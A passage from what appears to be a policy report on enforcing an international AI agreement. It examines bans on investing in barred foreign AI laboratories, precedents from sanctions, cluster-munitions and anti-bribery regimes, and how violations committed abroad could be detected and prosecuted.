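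The Treasury can also order an investor to sell a banned stake, which punishes the investor but may have little effect on the laboratory. If the laboratory issued new shares for $500 million and the investor must later sell them to someone else, the laboratory keeps the money. To prevent this, an AI agreement would have to stop the payment before it left the member's banks.

### Earlier international bans on capital

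The American programme is one country's law, but the UN Security Council has several times ordered every UN member to cut off funds to a country or territory. After the white minority government of Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, broke away from Britain in 1965, the Council gradually tightened sanctions on it. In Resolution 253 of May 1968, the Council ordered states not to provide investment funds or any other financial resources to the government or to businesses there, and to stop their nationals and anyone on their territory from doing so. The ban exempted pensions and payments for medical, humanitarian and educational purposes. Because it covered all other financial resources, it did not have the American regulation's gap for loans.

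Compliance was poor where it mattered most. South Africa and Portugal, which then ruled neighbouring Mozambique, refused to apply the sanctions. Switzerland, which was not a UN member, did not consider itself bound. In the early 1970s, firms and banks in Austria, Switzerland and West Germany helped finance a large expansion of Rhodesia's main steelworks through intermediaries. The Security Council's sanctions committee investigated after a newspaper exposed the scheme. Rhodesia's economy grew quickly until the middle of the decade, when the guerrilla war and the oil shock did more damage than the sanctions had.

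Foreign companies already in Rhodesia also helped, because many kept their subsidiaries there. The government stopped the subsidiaries from sending profits home, so they reinvested the money locally. An AI laboratory's foreign subsidiary could do the same if it earned enough from selling AI services. A ban on new investment would have little effect on such a subsidiary, so members would have to require the parent to sell or close it.

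In August 2017 the UN Security Council required states to ban new joint ventures with North Korean partners and the expansion of existing ones. A month later, Resolution 2375 gave states 120 days to close existing ventures unless a UN committee approved them. It exempted hydroelectric projects with China and a port and railway project with Russia. The UN's panel of experts kept finding ventures that had continued past the deadline, many of them with Chinese or Russian partners. A ban of this kind needs monitoring, and a powerful member can end that monitoring, as Russia did when it vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024.

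The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a narrower clause on non-members. Article 4 bars members from giving new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exporting plants, equipment or technology that would help non-members produce the chemicals. Equipment that helps to contain, recycle or replace the chemicals is exempt. The clause covers only governments' own support, so private banks can still finance these exports.

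Compliance is hard to judge because the clause soon had almost no states left to apply to. By 2009 every UN member had joined the protocol. Many writers say the trade bans in the same article drew in reluctant states, but the rule on credits was a small part of that pressure. An AI agreement could easily copy the rule. Governments would only have to keep their export credit agencies and state investment funds out of foreign AI projects, while still supporting exports of inspection or safety equipment. The rule would matter most for members that own large investment funds.

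### Allies that still allow the deals

America's allies have moved much more slowly. In January 2025 the European Commission issued a non-binding recommendation that EU governments review their investors' foreign deals in chips, AI and quantum technology going back to 2021, and report on them by mid-2026. It did not ask governments to block any deals. Britain can intervene in some foreign acquisitions under its National Security and Investment Act, but only if the target has a sufficient link to the United Kingdom. Taiwan is stricter than either. Its companies have needed approval to invest in China since the early 1990s, and the government refuses some advanced chip projects.

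Rhodium Group reported in late October 2026 that the Treasury was worried that European and other foreign drug companies could still invest in Chinese biotechnology while American ones could not. Rhodium expects Washington to use the economic security clauses in recent trade agreements to press its trading partners for similar rules. American law already gives other countries an incentive to adopt such rules, because the Treasury can exempt certain deals involving a third country if that country addresses the security problem itself.

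A ban by one state tends to affect who funds a foreign AI developer more than whether it gets funded. Suppose a Chinese laboratory plans to raise $500 million for a training run by selling American investors a tenth of its shares, which values the company at $5 billion. If the Americans are barred, investors elsewhere might value it at $4.5 billion. The laboratory would then have to sell 11.1% of its shares to raise the same $500 million. This would leave the founders slightly poorer but would not delay the training run.

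The Treasury conceded in 2024 that investors from other countries, including some that are not American allies, might replace US investors in banned deals. For example, the Financial Times had already reported that year that a venture fund of Saudi Arabia's state oil company, Aramco, had joined a funding round of about $400 million for Zhipu, a leading Beijing AI developer.

Foreign developers should find it harder to replace banned investment as the sums grow. Many funds can replace a $50 million American investment, but only a few state funds and giant technology companies can supply $20 billion. An AI agreement would therefore gain more from persuading the owners of the largest funds, such as the Gulf states, to join than from adding a dozen members with little capital.

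### What investors bring besides money

The argument for banning deals that others might fund anyway is that investors bring more than capital. The Treasury lists the other benefits as higher standing, management help, contacts with skilled staff, market access and easier fundraising later. An experienced American investor might find a chief scientist for a laboratory or introduce it to a cloud provider, which a passive foreign fund could not do.

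Research on ordinary start-ups supports this. Hsu (2004), in *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?*, compared competing offers to the same young companies. Founders were about three times as likely to accept an offer from a highly reputed investor, and sold such investors shares at a 10–14% discount because they valued something other than the cash.

In *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend (2016) tested whether investors' attention has an effect of its own. They studied American companies that already had investors when a new airline route made visits quicker. The companies then produced about 3% more patents, and other inventors cited each patent about 6% more often. The new routes hadn't changed which investor backed each company, so the difference probably came from closer involvement.

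These effects are modest, and both studies concern young American companies. A laboratory founded by famous researchers needs fewer introductions, and it may already know more about training frontier models than any investor. Losing American investors would matter to such a laboratory mainly if it could not replace their money.

The cost of compliance is the weakest of the objections, at least under the current rules. In 2024 the Treasury estimated that compliance would cost investors a total of $4.2 million to $9.2 million a year, or about $13,000 to $29,000 for each potentially covered deal. That is negligible compared with the cost of a frontier training run. The government's own costs may be much higher, since Congress authorised $150 million a year for the programme in fiscal years 2026 and 2027, according to Seward & Kissel's *Congress Passes Expanded Outbound Investment Controls and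 Broader Sanctions Authorities*. The proposed ban would also raise investors' costs, because far more companies develop some kind of AI system than train models above 10²³ operations.

A more serious objection is that a ban would mean losing insight into foreign developers. An investor with a board seat learns what a laboratory plans to train, whom it has hired and when it expects to finish. The Treasury said in 2024 that notifications would help it see where American money was going and improve the rules. If it now bans investment in all covered AI developers, it will stop receiving those notifications at the time when the American government most wants to know what Chinese laboratories can do.

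Members of an AI agreement could recover some of this information by requiring their investors to report any request for money from a barred laboratory. A laboratory raising billions has to show many potential investors its plans, budget and often its expected computing needs. Those in member states would have to pass the documents on. The laboratory might approach only investors in non-member states, but it would then have fewer bidders and would probably get worse terms.

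## Passive and indirect investment in barred AI developers

An investor forbidden to make a deal with a barred AI developer can still own part of it. The investment may be passive, meaning that it gives no control or special influence, as when a pension fund holds the developer's shares because an index fund bought them on a stock exchange. An investor's money may also reach the developer indirectly, through a foreign fund, a lender or a parent company. Some of these holdings give the developer no money, while others fund it as directly as a venture deal does. American rules permit many of both kinds.

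### When the developer receives new money

Suppose a pension fund puts $10 billion into an index fund, which buys shares in many companies in the proportions that a published index sets. If the index gives a barred developer a weight of 0.05%, the pension fund's exposure is $5 million. The index fund normally buys the shares from another investor, so the developer gets nothing. But if the fund buys new shares that the developer is issuing, the developer receives the $5 million, less the banks' fees, and can spend it on processors.

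Bonds work the same way, since only the first buyer lends to the company. A new loan always supplies the company with money. A limited partner, who puts money into a fund and leaves the decisions to its manager, finances the developer whenever the fund buys new shares from it. A derivative can be a contract under which a bank pays the pension fund whatever the shares gain. The bank usually protects itself by buying existing shares, which gives the developer no money.

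Investment in a diversified parent company is harder to classify. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, develops the Qwen AI models. Buying its shares on an exchange provides no money to the Qwen team, but in September 2025 Alibaba raised about $3.2 billion by selling bonds that convert into shares, and planned to spend most of it on data centres and other cloud infrastructure. Even if a parent promises to spend new funds on warehouses, it can then spend the profits it had set aside for warehouses on its AI laboratory.

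| Route | Does the developer get new money? | Current US outbound investment rule |
|---|---|---|
| Existing listed shares | No | Allowed, with no dollar limit |
| New shares from a company already listed | Yes | Allowed if identical to the shares already trading |
| Index fund | Only if the fund buys new shares | Allowed if the fund is registered in the United States |
| Limited partner's stake in a foreign fund | Yes, if the fund buys new shares | Allowed up to $2 million, or with a promise from the fund |
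| Ordinary loan or new bond | Yes | Not covered unless the lender gets some of an owner's rights |
| Derivative | Usually not | Allowed if it gives no right to shares or assets |
| Listed shares in a parent company | Only if the parent issues them and passes the money on | Allowed |

### What a lower share price does

Buying existing shares still helps a developer a little, because demand supports the price at which it can sell new ones. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion wants to raise $1 billion, so it must issue 5% more shares. If index funds in member states sell their holdings and the price falls by 2%, the developer must issue 5.1% more instead, which costs existing owners about $20 million. Investors elsewhere may also buy the cheaper shares and push the price back up.

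Studies of earlier boycotts mostly found small effects. In 1999 Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan found that the campaign to sell shares in companies doing business in apartheid South Africa had little discernible effect on the companies' value. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk reported in 2009 that American alcohol, tobacco and gambling shares, which many institutions avoid, had returned roughly 3% a year more than comparable shares. Those higher returns would mean the companies pay more for capital, though later researchers attributed much of the difference to other features of the companies.

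A stock market listing helps an AI developer in two further ways. The developer can pay researchers in shares that they can sell, so a higher share price lets it hire more of them. The listing also lets early investors sell their shares. A venture fund is more willing to finance a young laboratory if it expects index funds to buy its shares five years later, even though none of the index funds' money will go to the laboratory. A ban on passive holdings would therefore harm the funding of future laboratories more than it would harm a laboratory that has already listed.

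### The American exceptions

The US Treasury Department's outbound investment regulation (section 850.501, *Excepted transaction*) lets Americans buy any security that trades on an exchange or over the counter in any country. It also exempts investments in funds registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and most derivatives. A buyer loses the exemption by obtaining rights, such as the right to appoint a director, that go beyond the standard protections for minority shareholders. Those protections include the power to block a sale of the whole company.

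The Treasury Department (2024) made these exceptions because a buyer on an exchange is unlikely to supply the contacts, advice and standing that often come with a direct deal. When one commenter urged it to close the "passive-index loophole", the Treasury replied that the exceptions were deliberate and not a loophole. That answer is reasonable for a programme about know-how and reputation, but an AI agreement would be trying to stop a training run, where money matters even without advice.

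The exceptions also cover some purchases that pay the developer directly. In December 2025 guidance, the Treasury confirmed that Americans may buy new shares from a listed company if they are interchangeable with shares already trading, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for U.S. Outbound Investment Regime* (2026). They may also buy instruments that convert into listed shares. An American fund could therefore pay a listed Chinese developer $1 billion for new shares, while an individual could not invest $100,000 in an unlisted developer that trains models above the limit.

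The same guidance reversed the Treasury Department's 2024 position on shareholders' right to nominate directors. Chinese company law gives this right to holders of quite small stakes. Treasury had said that the right went beyond standard protections, a position that in effect capped how much of some companies an American could hold. It now treats nominating a director as compatible with passive investment, but still not appointing one.

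The rule is much stricter for stakes in foreign funds. The Treasury first considered exempting either passive partners that supplied no more than half of a fund's assets or those that committed $1 million or less. Commenters strongly preferred the first option. One sampled 400 investments in its own funds and found that 255 exceeded $1 million. The Treasury nevertheless chose a dollar limit and doubled it to $2 million, counted across all the fund's related vehicles. It reasoned that a laboratory can use the name of a well-known pension fund to attract other investors, even if the pension fund gives it no advice.

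A larger investor can still join the fund if it first gets a binding promise that its own capital will not go into barred deals. If an American pension fund supplies 30% of a fund that plans to put $100 million into a barred laboratory, $30 million of that would ordinarily be the pension fund's. With the promise, the laboratory still gets $100 million, because the other partners supply all of it and the pension fund's $30 million goes into companies that they would otherwise have helped to finance. One commenter warned of this and said the promise should cover all the fund's capital, but the Treasury required it only for the American share.

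Several commenters also asked for a general exemption for small deals, such as stakes below 5% or investments of up to $10 million. The Treasury refused because even a small sum can bring a young company useful connections. Congress has since told it to set a minimum. The proposal of October 2026 would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would still exclude stock purchases, ABC News reported. It would continue to cover the $92,478 investment for which the Treasury fined Amidi. For stakes in foreign funds, the 2025 act keeps both ways of qualifying but lets the Treasury set the dollar limit.

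Congress has loosened the rules for stock market listings. In 2024 the Treasury counted a bank's purchase of unlisted shares for resale in an initial public offering as a covered investment, because the offering gave the company capital and access to the market. Cleary Gottlieb notes that the act exempts these temporary purchases, along with bank lending that is secondary to a covered deal. If the Treasury adopts its ban on private investment in all Chinese AI developers and keeps the exemption for purchases of listed shares, those developers will have a stronger reason to list early.

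### The ban on Chinese military companies' securities

In November 2020 President Trump separately barred Americans from buying the listed securities of companies that the Defense Department had linked to China's armed forces. In June 2021 President Biden replaced the list with one of 59 companies in defence and surveillance technology. The ban also covers derivatives of these securities and funds that hold them in any amount, but not unlisted shares. The outbound rule takes parts of its definition of a listed security from this ban, so each programme covers roughly what the other leaves out.

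The ban set no minimum weight, so a single banned company would have put a whole index fund off limits to Americans. The main index providers, MSCI, FTSE Russell and S&P Dow Jones, therefore removed the companies from their indexes within weeks, which spared millions of savers from having to check their funds' holdings. The New York Stock Exchange also delisted China's three big state telephone companies in January 2021, after reversing its decision twice in a week.

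Share prices fell noticeably, but often only briefly. Shares in the phone maker Xiaomi fell about 10% in Hong Kong the day after the Defense Department designated it in January 2021. A federal judge blocked the designation in March for lack of evidence, and the government dropped it in May. China Mobile's shares sank to their lowest in more than a decade, then recovered within weeks as investors in mainland China bought them.

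The ban also did not cut these companies off from new capital. China Telecom raised about $7 billion by listing in Shanghai in August 2021, and China Mobile raised slightly more there in January 2022. Both were profitable state companies with a huge home market, so their experience is weak evidence of how a ban would affect an AI laboratory that loses money every year.

SenseTime, a Chinese AI company known for face recognition, is a closer comparison. The Treasury put it on the list on 10 December 2021, while it was selling shares for its Hong Kong listing. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American buyers, and began trading on 30 December, after a delay of less than three weeks. It raised about $740 million, close to its original target, because Chinese investors, several of them state-backed, increased their orders.

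The case also exposed a weakness in the ban's wording, which covers only the companies named on the list, not their parents or subsidiaries. The Treasury had named a different company in the SenseTime group from the one going public. SenseTime still excluded American investors, presumably because it expected the Treasury to correct the list. An AI agreement that bars investment in a company should cover its whole corporate group from the start.

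The order was meant to end American ownership, but it gave investors a year to sell their holdings without requiring them to do so. Anyone who missed the deadline could keep the shares and needed a licence to sell them, so some of the shares stayed in American ownership.

### Cluster munitions and the meaning of "assist"

The closest treaty precedent concerns cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Members of the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions promise never to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to produce them. The text does not mention investment, but more than thirty governments have said the promise prohibits it. Others, including Germany and Japan, have disagreed.

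The argument for the wider reading is that a factory needs capital, so a promise not to assist would mean little if a member's banks could finance one. The argument for the narrower reading is that governments could have named investment and did not, and that it is hard to see how buying a share from another investor assists production at all. The first argument is sound for new money and the second for existing shares, which is a reason to treat the two kinds of transaction separately.

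MIRI's draft AI treaty avoids half of this dispute by listing funding among the forbidden kinds of help. But buying existing shares doesn't fund the company in any ordinary sense, so a government that didn't want to restrict its stock market could make that argument and still comply with the text.

Eleven countries have passed laws that expressly forbid investment in cluster munitions producers. Three of these laws differ in ways that matter for an AI agreement.

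| Law | What it bans | Passive holdings | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 2007 | Loans, guarantees and purchases of producers' securities | Funds that track an index are exempt | The government failed for years to publish the list of producers that the law required |
| Netherlands, 2013 | Financial firms' loans to producers and purchases of their securities | Exempt if producers make up less than 5% of the index or outside fund | 5% of a $10 billion fund is $500 million |
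| Switzerland, 2013 | Directly financing production; also shares and bonds, if the aim is to get round that ban | No separate threshold | Prosecutors must prove the aim |

The Swiss test exempts almost every passive investor, because a pension fund that buys a producer's shares for the dividends is not trying to get around the ban. In a 2020 referendum, about 57% of Swiss voters rejected a stricter rule proposed by campaigners. It would have barred pension funds, foundations and the central bank from investing in any company that earned more than 5% of its revenue from war material of any kind.

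In 2017 the Dutch peace organisation PAX found 166 financial institutions with $31 billion invested in six producers of cluster munitions. A year later it found 88 with about $9 billion in seven producers. Most of the fall came from PAX removing two American companies, Textron and Orbital ATK, from its list because they were no longer involved in production. Their investors dropped out of the count without selling any shares. Most of the remaining investors were in the United States, South Korea and China, none of which has joined the convention.

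Investors may have influenced Textron's decision to stop making cluster munitions in 2016, but the company cited weak orders and difficulty getting US approval for foreign sales. The link is clearer for Hanwha, a South Korean conglomerate that also sells solar panels in Europe. After years on European investors' exclusion lists, it moved its cluster munitions business into a separate company in 2020. Hanwha became acceptable to those investors, but the new company kept making the munitions.

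For both companies, cluster munitions were a small part of the business and cheap to give up. A diversified parent with an AI laboratory might likewise respond to investors by closing the laboratory or selling it to someone who will keep it running. An independent developer whose only product is frontier models cannot drop them to please its shareholders, so pressure on its share price is much less likely to change what it does.

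### Two Hong Kong listings

In January 2026 two Chinese developers of large AI models went public in Hong Kong. Zhipu, based in Beijing, began trading on 8 January and raised about $560 million. MiniMax, based in Shanghai, followed a day later and raised about $620 million. All of this was new capital for the companies, which were spending heavily on research and computing.

Cornerstone investors, who commit to buy before the sale in return for a guaranteed allocation, took about two-thirds of Zhipu's offering and more than half of MiniMax's. Zhipu's cornerstone investors were mainly Chinese funds and insurers. MiniMax's included Alibaba, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the South Korean asset manager Mirae Asset, and Eastspring, which belongs to the British-listed insurer Prudential. In each sale, the Hong Kong public applied for more than a thousand times the shares first set aside for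 them, partly with borrowed money.

American law treated the two companies differently before trading began. Zhipu had been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since January 2025. The Treasury Department explains that an American may not make a covered investment in a listed company that does any of the specified AI work, even if its models fall below the computing threshold that would otherwise trigger a ban. MiniMax was not on the list, so whether an American could make a covered investment in it depended on what its models were for and how much computation was used to train them.

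Once trading began, Americans could buy shares in either company without limit. They may even have been able to commit to buying them before then. Sixteen days before Zhipu's debut, the Treasury said that shares promised before a listing can qualify for the exception if they are publicly traded when the buyer acquires them. In Hong Kong, however, new shares normally become valid at 8 a.m. on the first day, an hour before trading opens. An American who signed up for the offering could therefore have acquired the shares about an hour too early to qualify.

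The ban on military companies' securities did not apply, because neither developer was on the list of those companies. It could apply to Zhipu later. Cleary Gottlieb reports that the 2025 act directs the president to consider adding companies from several other government lists, including the Entity List.

Abu Dhabi, South Korea and Britain had no comparable ban on their own investors. American savers also took part indirectly in MiniMax's share sale, because many American index funds own stock in Alibaba, which bought new MiniMax shares. Each saver's portion of that purchase was tiny, and no American rule required anyone to trace it.

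If South Korea, Britain and the United Arab Emirates had belonged to an AI agreement that forbade members' investors to buy new shares, MiniMax would have lost several of its largest backers. So many other investors had applied for shares that it would probably have raised the money anyway, perhaps at a lower price. SenseTime had raised its money without American investors four years earlier.

### Thresholds, checks and deadlines

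An AI agreement should ban new funding for barred developers, whether or not they are publicly traded. The ban should cover initial public offerings, later share issues, new bonds and large loans, as well as private deals. A minimum of about $50,000, as in the Treasury's proposal, would exempt small savers, but it should apply to each investor's total purchases over a year. Index funds should have to decline new shares and buy on the exchange afterwards if they need to match their index.

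Existing shares need less attention. If the agreement's technical body published a list of barred developers, index providers could remove them at their next regular review, as they did with the Chinese military companies. Until then, members could let a fund hold up to 1% of its assets in such companies. For the $10 billion fund, the limit would be $100 million, well above the 0.05% holding but far below the Dutch limit.

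Pension funds and other large investors would also have to check where other funds invest their money. Anyone committing more than $2 million to a private fund could be required to get a promise that none of the fund's capital, including what it places in other funds, will go to a barred developer. Many managers would accept this to keep pension money from member countries. Checking the promise would depend partly on ownership registers, and a manager could still run a separate fund for investors from non-member countries.

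The test for a parent company needs to measure the share of its spending that goes to a barred laboratory, since a laboratory may spend billions before it earns anything. The American rule sets the limit for foreign parents at half, so a company with $40 billion in annual capital spending could put $19 billion of it into a barred laboratory and remain outside the rule on that measure. Members could set the limit at a tenth and forbid purchases of new shares or bonds issued by any parent above it.

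Deadlines should depend on whether the developer has received the money. The American programme exempts binding commitments made before 2 January 2025, according to the Treasury Department's *Additional Information on Final Regulations Implementing Outbound Investment Executive Order (E.O. 14105)* (2024). A pension fund that promised a foreign fund $200 million in 2024 can still pay it in 2027, and the foreign fund can pass it on to a laboratory. An AI agreement would have to stop such payments on the day a developer is listed, and protect investors in members' courts if a fund sues them for breaking the contract.

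Members can give existing shareholders longer to sell, because a sale takes nothing away from the developer. A year would be enough for listed shares, and members should still let investors who miss the deadline sell afterwards. The only buyers for an unlisted stake may be the founders or an outside fund, who would pay very little if they knew the seller had a deadline. Members could let the investor keep such a stake if the investor gives the developer no more money or advice, and if any dividends or sale proceeds go into a blocked account until the developer accepts inspections.

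## Finding and proving violations committed abroad

A member can enforce a ban on working for or funding a foreign laboratory only if it can find out who broke the ban and prove it in court. The government that hosts the laboratory has little reason to help.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer loses her job when an AI agreement halts her employer's training runs. She begins working from her flat in a member state, fixing training code for a company identified in her new contract only as "the client". She works through a staffing contractor in a second member state, which pays her $200,000 a month. The client is a laboratory in a non-member state, and the agreement's technical body has listed it as barred. After ten months she hears that police have questioned a former colleague, and she moves to the laboratory's country.

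Prosecutors would have to show that she is a citizen, that she did the work, that the barred laboratory received it, and that she knew this or had good reason to suspect it. Her citizenship is on record at home, but the evidence for the other points is spread across three countries.

| Evidence | Who holds it | If the host state refuses to help |
|---|---|---|
| Her tax returns and bank statements | Her home tax office and bank | Available, at least for the months before she left |
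| The contractor's invoices to the laboratory | The contractor and its bank | Available from the second member state |
| Flights and border crossings | Airlines and border police | Departures are available, but the host's entry records are not |
| Code changes and messages | The laboratory, the contractor and their online service providers | Available only if someone in a member state has a copy |
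| Published papers | Anyone | Available, but the laboratory can leave her name off |
| Colleagues' accounts of her work | The colleagues | Available only from those who leave or make contact |

### Following the money

A violator's pay would probably be the first clue, because banks have to report suspicious income. Moving the money to an account in a third country might not hide it, since more than 100 jurisdictions send each other yearly data on foreigners' bank accounts. But a tax office generally needs the sending government's permission to use that data in a non-tax case. Members of an AI agreement could give each other that permission in advance.

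Payments that pass through several companies are harder to trace, but each transfer leaves a bank record. Charles Finkel, a former executive at the Brazilian subsidiary of a Swiss security-printing company, pleaded guilty in New York in October 2026 over a scheme to pay a Brazilian official more than $14 million in bribes. According to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026), Finkel's consulting company sent the money in more than 70 payments to a company that belonged to the official's wife.

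Bank records would not show what the engineer did or what she knew. She could say that she never learned who the client was. A permit rule like the one for American chip engineers would weaken that defence. Members could also require contractors to tell their staff who the final customer is.

### Who owns the contractor

Suppose the laboratory's founder secretly owns the contractor through a holding company. Proving this would help show where the engineer's work went. Many governments keep registers of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. The usual threshold is a stake of about 25%, so five owners with 20% each may not be listed unless one of them controls the company in some other way.

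The United States has largely abandoned its register of company owners. Congress required the register in 2021, and the Treasury expected about 32 million companies to report. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered to do business there still have to report, but they can leave out their American owners.

The setback was smaller in the European Union. The EU's highest court ruled in November 2022 that letting the general public search the registers violated owners' privacy, and several countries closed theirs to the public within days. A 2024 directive gives access to journalists and campaigners who can show a legitimate interest, and police and tax offices never lost access. A European prosecutor could therefore still look up the engineer's contractor, though a reporter would find it harder to find the link and alert the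 prosecutor. If the contractor were a Delaware company, there might be no federal record of its owners.

### A colleague's report

Someone on the engineer's team could supply much of what the documents lack. Insiders also exposed the breaches by Kollmorgen's Turkish subsidiary and much of what happened in Project Raven. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. A percentage works well when a large company pays the fine, but would offer little to someone who reported one engineer. Members of an AI agreement would do better to pay fixed sums, perhaps several million dollars for evidence of a large training run.

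The best witnesses to a violation have often taken part in it. Bradley Birkenfeld, an American banker at the Swiss bank UBS, told US authorities how the bank helped Americans hide money from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which Swiss bank secrecy had kept them from learning. He went to prison for his part in the scheme, and in 2012 the IRS awarded him $104 million for the information. An engineer who read only about the prison sentence might stay silent, so an AI statute should promise leniency to participants who report early.

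Whistleblowers are also harder to protect across borders. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive forbids employers to retaliate, and a 2025 California law protects some staff at frontier AI developers. Neither stops a non-member state from prosecuting a local programmer for revealing trade secrets. MIRI's draft treaty offers asylum, which would help such a programmer more than employment law would, provided the programmer could leave the country.

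### Asking another government for evidence or a suspect

The contractor's records are in the second member state, where the home state's police have no powers. To get the records, the home state's authorities send a formal request for mutual legal assistance, and a court or prosecutor in the second state orders the contractor and its bank to hand them over. A 2013 review for President Obama found that foreign requests to the United States for online records took about ten months on average.

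Many states will provide evidence or extradite a suspect only if the conduct is also a crime under their own law, a requirement called dual criminality. Articles 9 and 10 of the OECD's *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions* (1997) treat this requirement as met for any offence the convention covers. A party may not use bank secrecy to refuse evidence in a criminal case. A party that refuses to extradite someone only because that person is its citizen must pass the case to its own prosecutors. Drafters of an AI agreement could copy these rules almost word for word.

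The rules would get the invoices from the second member state, but they would not bind the host, so they would not require it to return the engineer. Her home state could ask the host to extradite her on another charge that both countries recognise, such as tax evasion if she hid her income. But under speciality, a common rule of extradition law, a state may try an extradited person only for the offences for which the other state surrendered them. The home state could punish her for the tax evasion but not for the training code, unless the host agreed.

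Some countries would try a defendant in her absence. European human rights law allows this if she knew of the trial and chose to stay away, or if she can have a new trial later. American federal courts cannot begin a criminal trial without the defendant. In 2009 a court in Milan convicted 23 absent Americans, nearly all of them CIA officers, of kidnapping an Egyptian cleric in the city. None went to prison in Italy, but the Italian courts seized the villa where one of them had planned to retire. Portuguese police detained another at Lisbon airport in 2015.

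### If she never comes home

The engineer's flat, savings and pension rights may still be in her home state, which can freeze them once it has enough evidence and confiscate them after a conviction. Finkel agreed to a $14.85 million forfeiture judgment, according to MLex's *Former Sicpa executive to forfeit $14.8 million after plea*. But an engineer who plans her departure can sell the flat and move the money before the state freezes them, so a court should be able to freeze assets as soon as investigators have solid grounds for suspicion. She should then get a quick hearing at which she can object.

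People charged with violations committed abroad can risk arrest when they travel for many years afterwards. American prosecutors announced charges in 2013 against Jald Jensen, a former sales manager at the aircraft maintenance company BizJet, for bribing officials in Latin America. Interpol and Panama's border police caught him in May 2026. He reached the United States in September and pleaded guilty in October, thirteen years after the announcement. The engineer might similarly be safe in the host country but risk arrest during a stopover elsewhere.

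The host's protection can also end. In 2020 Cape Verde arrested Alex Saab, a Colombian-born businessman close to Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, when his plane stopped to refuel. President Biden pardoned Saab in a prisoner exchange in 2023. After American forces captured Maduro in January 2026, Venezuela's new leadership deported Saab to the United States, where he pleaded guilty to money laundering and agreed to forfeit $195 million (Goodman, 2026, *Maduro ally Alex Saab pleads guilty in federal money laundering case*).

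She would also miss weddings and funerals at home, and laboratories in member states would probably never hire her again. These losses are hardest on someone with ageing parents or a partner who doesn't want to emigrate. A member state could draw such people back by offering a reduced penalty to anyone who returns within a year and describes the project in full.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers here are assumptions, chosen only to show how the steps combine. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the authorities detect the engineer's work, a 50% chance that they can then prove it, and a 20% chance that they ever get her into custody:

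0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, or 5%

British courts convicted a similar share of the people who left to join Islamic State, about 4%.

Suppose the penalty is five years in prison and a $1 million fine. Her expected penalty is then three months in prison and $50,000. If the laboratory pays her $2 million a year more than she could earn at home, she gains $6 million in three years. For the expected penalty to match that gain, the full penalty would have to be as bad for her as losing $120 million, and doubling the sentence would fall far short of that.

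Raising the chance of custody helps more. If police could arrest her before she left, the overall chance would rise to about 25%, and the break-even penalty would fall to $24 million. Confiscating her property without having her in custody would also help. If a court could take $4 million of it after trying her in her absence, the expected loss would be 25% of that, or $1 million, which is twenty times the expected fine.

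The calculation leaves out shame, loyalty and fear of exile, which may deter many people more than the fine does. It also uses the same chance of custody for everyone, but the people most willing to go are probably those who never plan to return, and their chance is well below 20%.

### The record on foreign bribery

The OECD's bribery convention is the best-measured test of punishing people and companies for what they do abroad. Its jurisdiction rule is weaker than the Chemical Weapons Convention's, because Article 4 requires a member to prosecute its citizens for bribery abroad only if its law already lets it prosecute them for other crimes abroad. But Article 2 also requires members to make companies liable.

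By the end of 2024 the convention's 46 members had convicted or sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies in criminal proceedings, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights* (2026). Sixteen members, more than a third of those that had accepted the duty, had not punished anyone. New criminal sanctions against individuals fell from about 30 a year before 2022 to about 22 a year afterwards. These figures cannot be used to calculate a detection rate, because nobody knows how many bribes companies paid in that time.

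A few countries did most of the early enforcement. Among the seven large economies in *Number of individuals and legal persons sanctioned or acquitted* (2013), a British government table, the United States had completed proceedings against 87 people and companies by 2011, Germany against 73, and the other five against 35 combined. Compliance Week reported that at least 66 of the 210 individuals sanctioned by then had received prison sentences.

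Members of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention review one another's laws and cases, and publish the results. No country can veto the findings about itself, whereas MIRI's draft agreement would let the United States or China block a finding. The reviews have sometimes worked. In 2006 Britain dropped an investigation into the arms company BAE's dealings with Saudi Arabia, citing national security. After years of criticism from the reviewers, Parliament passed a much stricter bribery law in 2010. Transparency International's *OECD Anti-Bribery Convention at 25* credits peer pressure and campaigners with much of the convention's early effect.

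Governments can also ignore the reviews. After its latest review, Spain had fully carried out only 15 of 70 recommendations and had done nothing about 34, according to the National Law Review's *Spain’s Wavering Commitment to Anti-Corruption Enforcement* (2025). Italy had not acted on 23 of its 48 recommendations.

### The American pause

In February 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to open no new foreign bribery cases for 180 days unless she made an individual exception. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Pausing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement* (2025), he argued that enforcement was harming American companies' ability to compete. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with Article 5 of the convention, which says national economic interest must not influence prosecutions.

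The U.S. Department of Justice resumed cases under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) in June 2025. Its new *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA)* (2025) require a senior official to approve each new case, and they favour cases that involve drug cartels, national security or lost business for identifiable American companies. The department brought seven actions in 2025, two of them against companies, and the Securities and Exchange Commission brought none. WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* (2026) called this the lowest level since the firm began counting in 2010. In 2024 the two agencies resolved 15 company cases for more than $1.7 billion, according to *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments* (2025).

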